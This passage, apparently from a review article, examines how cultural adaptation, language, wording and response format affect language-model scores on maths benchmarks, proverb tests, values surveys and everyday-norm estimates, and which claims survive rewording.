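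Typing errors can lower scores by similar amounts without any cultural change. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.8% to 91.0% as the number of typing errors rose. That experiment damaged the text far more than a few stray spaces would, so it is only a reason to check the typography. Karim and colleagues could do so by running the original American problems through the same software and putting the American details back in.

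Another risk is that changing a problem's units changes its answer. Tomar and colleagues' instructions allowed GPT-4o-mini to change units while keeping the values the same. If a problem about cutting a 3-foot board into 6-inch pieces is changed to use a 3-metre board and 6-centimetre pieces, the answer goes from 6 to 50. Three graduate students, all of Indian origin, checked the problems for such errors in all five settings.

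A problem can contain cultural errors even when its answer is correct. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapt 60 problems for pupils in India, Pakistan and Italy. Some Urdu and Sindhi versions turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-search competition for Eid, which is not an Eid tradition. The prompt for the Bengali versions specified pupils in India, but 77 of 101 references to money used the Bangladeshi taka. The models also used a narrow range of names, so a test they write may cover less of a culture than the number of problems suggests.

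### Language, names or numbers?

When a model does worse on an adapted problem, it may be because of the language, the names, or because the problem looks less like one the model has memorised. Newer studies change these factors one at a time.

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, October 2026) separates the effect of language from that of cultural details. Professional translators put 250 problems into Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. One version of the problems kept the foreign names, places and currencies, and the other replaced them with local ones. The table shows average accuracy across the six varieties.

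| Model | Translated only | Translated and localised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| Jais 2 8B | 65.7% | 60.7% |
| Nile-Chat 4B | 32.8% | 27.9% |
| Atlas-Chat 2B | 25.1% | 19.9% |

Local details made no significant difference to the three strongest models' scores. The variety of Arabic mattered more. GPT-5.4 scored 93.2% on the translated Jordanian problems and 84.4% on the Moroccan ones. Jais, Nile-Chat and Atlas-Chat each lost about five points, even though they were built for Arabic. Although their averages were equal, the strong models again got different problems wrong in the two versions.

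Part of the small models' loss may come from a change in digits rather than culture. Localising also replaced the digits with Arabic-Indic forms, except in the Moroccan version, which kept the digits used in English. Average accuracy across all 11 models fell by only 0.5 points in Moroccan Arabic, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points in the other varieties. However, the researchers saw only slight changes when they made each replacement separately, so the digits are probably not the whole explanation.

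In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested changes to names separately from changes to numbers in nine languages. Native speakers chose local names, such as Zainabu instead of Carla in Swahili. Changing only the names did not necessarily lower accuracy, and the average loss was small even when an irrelevant sentence was added.

| Model | Original problem | Local names and an irrelevant sentence | New numbers |
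|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.2% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 76.3% | 65.9% |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, either because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder or because the models had memorised the originals. Language had the largest effect. Gemini 3 Pro solved 98.0% of the original problems in English but 77.8% in Twi, a language of Ghana, and GPT-5 fell from 96.8% to 46.8%.

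Memorisation also complicates the studies by Karim and colleagues and Tomar and colleagues. An adapted problem looks less like the published one, which could lower accuracy whatever culture the new details came from. Replacing the American details with different American ones would be a control. If accuracy fell just as much, the cause would be the loss of a familiar text.

### Translation, rare words and missing concepts

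Liu and colleagues tried to separate translation errors from cultural difficulty in proverbs. They machine-translated Chinese proverbs and conversations into English, then corrected the translations by hand and replaced some names and places. One machine translation turned a phrase meaning "three years older" into "junior", as in a third-year university student. Accuracy rose after the corrections, and Liu and colleagues call this gain the language gap.

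The paper defines the culture gap as the remaining distance to the model's score on the original Chinese or English proverbs, whichever was higher. The gap was 5.7 points for the multilingual model mT0 and 19.4 for Llama 2 13B. But the English proverbs were a different set, and may have been easier or more familiar to the models. Comparing English and Chinese proverbs that native speakers find equally hard would better isolate the effect of culture.

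The effect of rare words is harder to separate from the effect of culture, because words from a small language are usually rare in the training data too. The tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, also tends to break such words into more pieces. In an example from Karim and colleagues, changing three names to Moldovan ones lengthened a problem from 104 to 109 tokens. They don't claim that this caused any errors. Their count of the details found in failed problems gives little support to the idea that names cause failures. People and family terms appeared in 91% of all problems and 89% of the failures, while money and commerce appeared in 35% and 45%. The count also included failures on the original American versions, so the gap for money could exist because problems about money are harder in any country.

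Invented words would control for rarity. If a problem about selling 64 "blickets" is as hard as one about selling 64 servings of sai bhaji, a Pakistani dish, then unfamiliar spelling is enough to explain the difficulty. The model can solve either problem without knowing what the word means.

Sometimes the meaning of an unfamiliar word does affect the answer. One GSM8K problem asks how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have. The Somali version replaces the animals with "maroodi", "shabeel" and "gorgor" and leaves the rest in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a gorgor for a giraffe, gave each one four legs instead of two, and answered 68 instead of 48. Its arithmetic was correct, so the error came from misunderstanding the word. Adding "a kind of bird" in brackets would test that explanation, and the same method would work for an unfamiliar image in a proverb.

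Attempts to supply missing cultural knowledge don't always improve a model's accuracy. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many communities, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79.4% correctly and GPT-5.5 76.3%, while most models scored below 40%. Versions of the small model Tiny Aya adapted to particular regions had no significant advantage on riddles from those regions. Letting GPT-5.5 search the web lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points. In many of the new errors, it gave the wrong thing from the right category.

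## Can a model's cultural values be measured if wording moves them?

A question such as "How important is God in your life?" has no right answer, so a tester can't tell which version a model got wrong, as they could with a proverb or an arithmetic problem. Researchers instead compare a model's answers with those of people around the world and report which countries it resembles. Rewording the questions usually preserves the broad direction of that resemblance, but it can change which country the model is closest to.

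### From ten answers to a point on a map

Many of these comparisons use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, based on ten questions from the international World Values Survey. The questions cover happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and the qualities children should learn. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a part religion plays in a society (World Values Survey, *WVS Cultural Map*, 2023). The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual freedom.

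Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, calculate positions in three steps. They take each country's average answer to each question and standardise it, so that 0 is the average across countries. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers on which countries differ most, and a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures most of the remaining differences. Finally, they rescale the two sums to match the published map:

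$$x = 1.81 \times PC_1 + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61 \times PC_2 - 0.01$$

A higher $x$ means more self-expression, and a higher $y$ means more secular values. A model's answers go through the same calculation, so a first sum of 1.5 would put the model at $x = 3.1$.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five GPT models on this map. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" or something similar, and averaged the results over ten such wordings for every model except GPT-3. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

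A country with average answers to every question would sit at (0.38, −0.01), about three units from the typical GPT position. So the models did poorly at their assigned role of answering as an average person. This makes it hard to tell whether the result reflects a model's values or its estimate of what most people think.

When the prompt described a person born and living in a particular country, GPT-4o moved closer to that country's survey position for 71% of countries, and its average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

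### How much of a position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this exercise with 12 models and tested how much the prompt's wording affected the answers. They wrote 30 versions of the instruction that precedes each question, combining ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones. In the neutral tone they only introduced the question, in the friendly one they invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and in the "combative" one they told it to answer directly and decisively. They also ran one of the neutral prompts ten times to measure ordinary variation between repeats.

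For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The three terms are standard deviations. The first measures variation between repeats of one prompt, the second variation across the 30 wordings, and the third how much the models' average answers to the question differ from one another. When the small model Gemma 2 2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, these were 1.62, 1.52 and 1.90:

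$$\text{NSR} = \frac{1.62 + 1.52}{1.90} = 1.65$$

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38.

Adding the two kinds of noise overstates the total, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. If the two kinds are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives Gemma a ratio of 1.17. Using that method on all the published figures would reduce the 49 noisy cases to about 37, still nearly a third of all cases.

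The bigger limitation is that the "signal" is the spread between the 12 models tested, not between human cultures. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if each model was fairly steady and its answers were far from the average Jordanian's. Adding one model with unusual answers would lower the ratio for the others. The ratio therefore shows whether a single answer is enough to tell one model from another, not whether it is enough to tell a model from a country. An average over many wordings is also steadier than a single answer.

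The table shows the positions of seven models under the neutral tone, and how many of the ten questions had a ratio above 1.

| Model | Self-expression ($x$) | Secular ($y$) | Noisy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 |
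| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 |

Yi 6B is less than 0.1 units from (3.35, 0.50), the position Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier study, yet it had more noisy questions than any other model. Qwen2.5 3B was steady on every question but landed far from the other models on the secular axis. Claude's count of noisy questions may be too low, because the researchers couldn't vary its random seed and recorded no variation between its repeats.

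Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tones pushed models towards self-expression and secular values, so averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove the effect, and the result would still depend on the mix of tones.

A model's ratio can also be low when its answers are unstable. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57, but 25 of the 29 other wordings gave a different answer from the first one. That count may overstate the instability, since the first answer could have been the unusual one. The standard deviation of Claude's answers was 1.23 points on the ten-point scale. Several other models always gave the maximum of 10, which kept the question's median ratio low.

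Two models could not be placed because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT 7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Counting a refusal as a neutral answer would make these models look perfectly steady on the questions they avoided. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the result. Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the original question, and the median ratio for that item was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's wording.

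Even so, the ten models that could be placed were all on the self-expression side of the map under the neutral tone, including three Qwen models and Yi from China. On the other axis, they ranged from clearly traditional to extremely secular. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the earlier GPT result, but that closeness comes from averaging widely scattered models. The evidence supports a shared lean towards self-expression, but not the broader claim that each model resembles Protestant Europe.

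### Format, other dimensions and steering

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such studies. The first is that results stay stable when the format changes. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions for which they had survey answers from 15 countries. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. The real shifts may be larger than reported, because the published formula multiplies each average by its share of the sample before subtracting. With equal samples, a shift of 0.2 would be reported as 0.1.

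The models also chose between cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. The change of role is the weaker test of consistency, because a career coach might reasonably value different things from a hiring manager.

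The second assumption is that a match on some cultural dimensions predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two, agreement was close to chance. This held for both the human survey data and the models' answers, so it is a reason not to generalise from a short survey rather than a fault in the models.

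The third is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With an automatically optimised prompt, they were still 1.94 times as far. The comparison is probably too harsh, because the human figures appear to be national averages, while the models picked one option per question. A real person's answers would also be further from a national average than two national averages are from each other.

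Newer models come closer to countries' survey results when asked to estimate a whole population's answers. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, what share of people would choose each option, and averaged ten repeats. Naming the country reduced the average distance between the models' estimates and the country's survey position by 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the study by Tao and colleagues. The improvement may come from the method as well as the models. Three of the four models still placed countries slightly too far towards self-expression, and the estimated positions often matched a survey from several years earlier better than the latest one.

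Khan and colleagues also showed that a result can depend on the response options. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking when they made GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. As in the study of Chinese regions, a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a full ranking. The ranking therefore can't be taken as a measure of how strongly GPT-4o prefers one country's people. The neutral answers don't prove that it has no preference, though, since a model can learn to give the acceptable answer when one is available.

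### Does the language of the prompt matter?

In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) reached the more reassuring conclusion that models express fairly consistent values within a single language. They gave six models a 24-question survey based on psychologist Geert Hofstede's work. Each model answered as 54 invented people who differed in nationality, age and gender, and the answers barely changed from one person to another.

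This stability is odd, because people of different nationalities should answer differently. It resembles the steering failure that Khan and colleagues reported, but their format changes tested something else. Zhong and colleagues did test one format change, shuffling the answer options, and compared its effect with that of switching the survey from English to Chinese. In the table, a value of 1 means the two sets of answers differed about as much as those of people from different nations.

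| Model | Options shuffled | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 1.36 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Changing the language had a larger effect than shuffling the options in four models and on average, but shuffling had the larger effect in Qwen 14B. A difference between languages therefore isn't necessarily cultural. Some of it could come from how a model handles a list of options in each language.

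Changing the prompt's language does not reliably make a model answer like the people who speak that language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), tested ten models in 11 languages and found that naming a culture brought answers closer to those of its people than using its language did. Naming the culture in its own language worked no better than naming it in English. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found similarly inconsistent effects in politics. The prompt's language shifted the position that models treated as neutral, but the gap between the same two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to another.

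### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Culture includes everyday norms as well as broad values. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models can estimate how people judge ordinary behaviour, such as laughing at a funeral or reading a newspaper on a bus. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, each pairing a behaviour with a situation, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society, five times per scenario.

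The researchers measured the pattern of differences between societies separately from the size of those differences. Suppose three societies rate a scenario −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4 has the pattern right, with a correlation of 1, but its differences are 0.4 times the real size. A model that estimates +1, 0 and −1 has the size right but the pattern backwards.

The models did badly on both measures. The ratio of estimated to real differences ranged from 0.43 to 0.49, and correcting for noise in the survey raised that range only to 0.47 to 0.54. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar.

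The weak correlation is the more serious problem. A forecaster who knows little about individual societies makes smaller errors by keeping the estimates close together. With a correlation of 0.3, the spread that minimises squared error is only about 0.3 times the real spread. Wider estimates would therefore help only if the models also predicted more accurately which societies are stricter.

This matters for the test of local languages, which covered 16 societies and 30 scenarios.

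| Model | Size of differences, English | Size, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

All four models improved on both measures, but Claude's differences doubled in size while its correlation hardly rose. Some of the added spread may come from how a model uses the rating scale in each language. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful check because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. None of the models recovered the real differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

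Other changes to the prompt made little difference to the main result. Eriksson and colleagues tried asking how appropriate a behaviour was instead of asking for a prediction of the average rating. Separately, they tried a scale of 0 to 100. Across four models and three versions of the prompt, the ratio stayed between 0.39 and 0.55. The original prompt was also accidentally missing a space before each scenario. Fixing this on part of the data changed the ratio by at most 0.06.

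The human ratings are also limited, because about 70% of respondents were students and the samples weren't nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings raised its correlation with the students' answers only from 0.28 to 0.30.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to its estimates for Australia. The models' ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among those of the 90 societies. So default ratings that look American may be close only to the model's own estimates of how Americans would answer.

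These results look worse than those of Daryani and colleagues, whose models mostly kept countries about as far apart as the survey did. One likely reason is that books and news reports cover religion, abortion and national pride far more than whether it is acceptable to talk on a bus in Algeria, and the survey's results are also published. The map also combines several questions into each coordinate, so errors on individual questions can cancel out.

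### Which claims survive rewording?

The best-supported claim about models' values is that they lean towards self-expression. This lean appeared in models from several countries and with different ways of asking, although nearly all the evidence comes from English prompts. The finding that models underestimate differences in everyday norms also held when the researchers changed the question, the scale and the language. Both claims are about the direction of an error, so they can hold even when the scores are quite noisy.

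Claims about exact positions are much weaker. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, a difference far too small to matter when a change of tone can move a model by more than two units. A ranking of models by how Western they are has the same problem unless the gaps between models are larger than the shifts caused by wording. Positions on the secular axis vary too much between models to support any general claim. A ranking of nationalities that disappears when a neutral option is added shouldn't be reported as a model's values.
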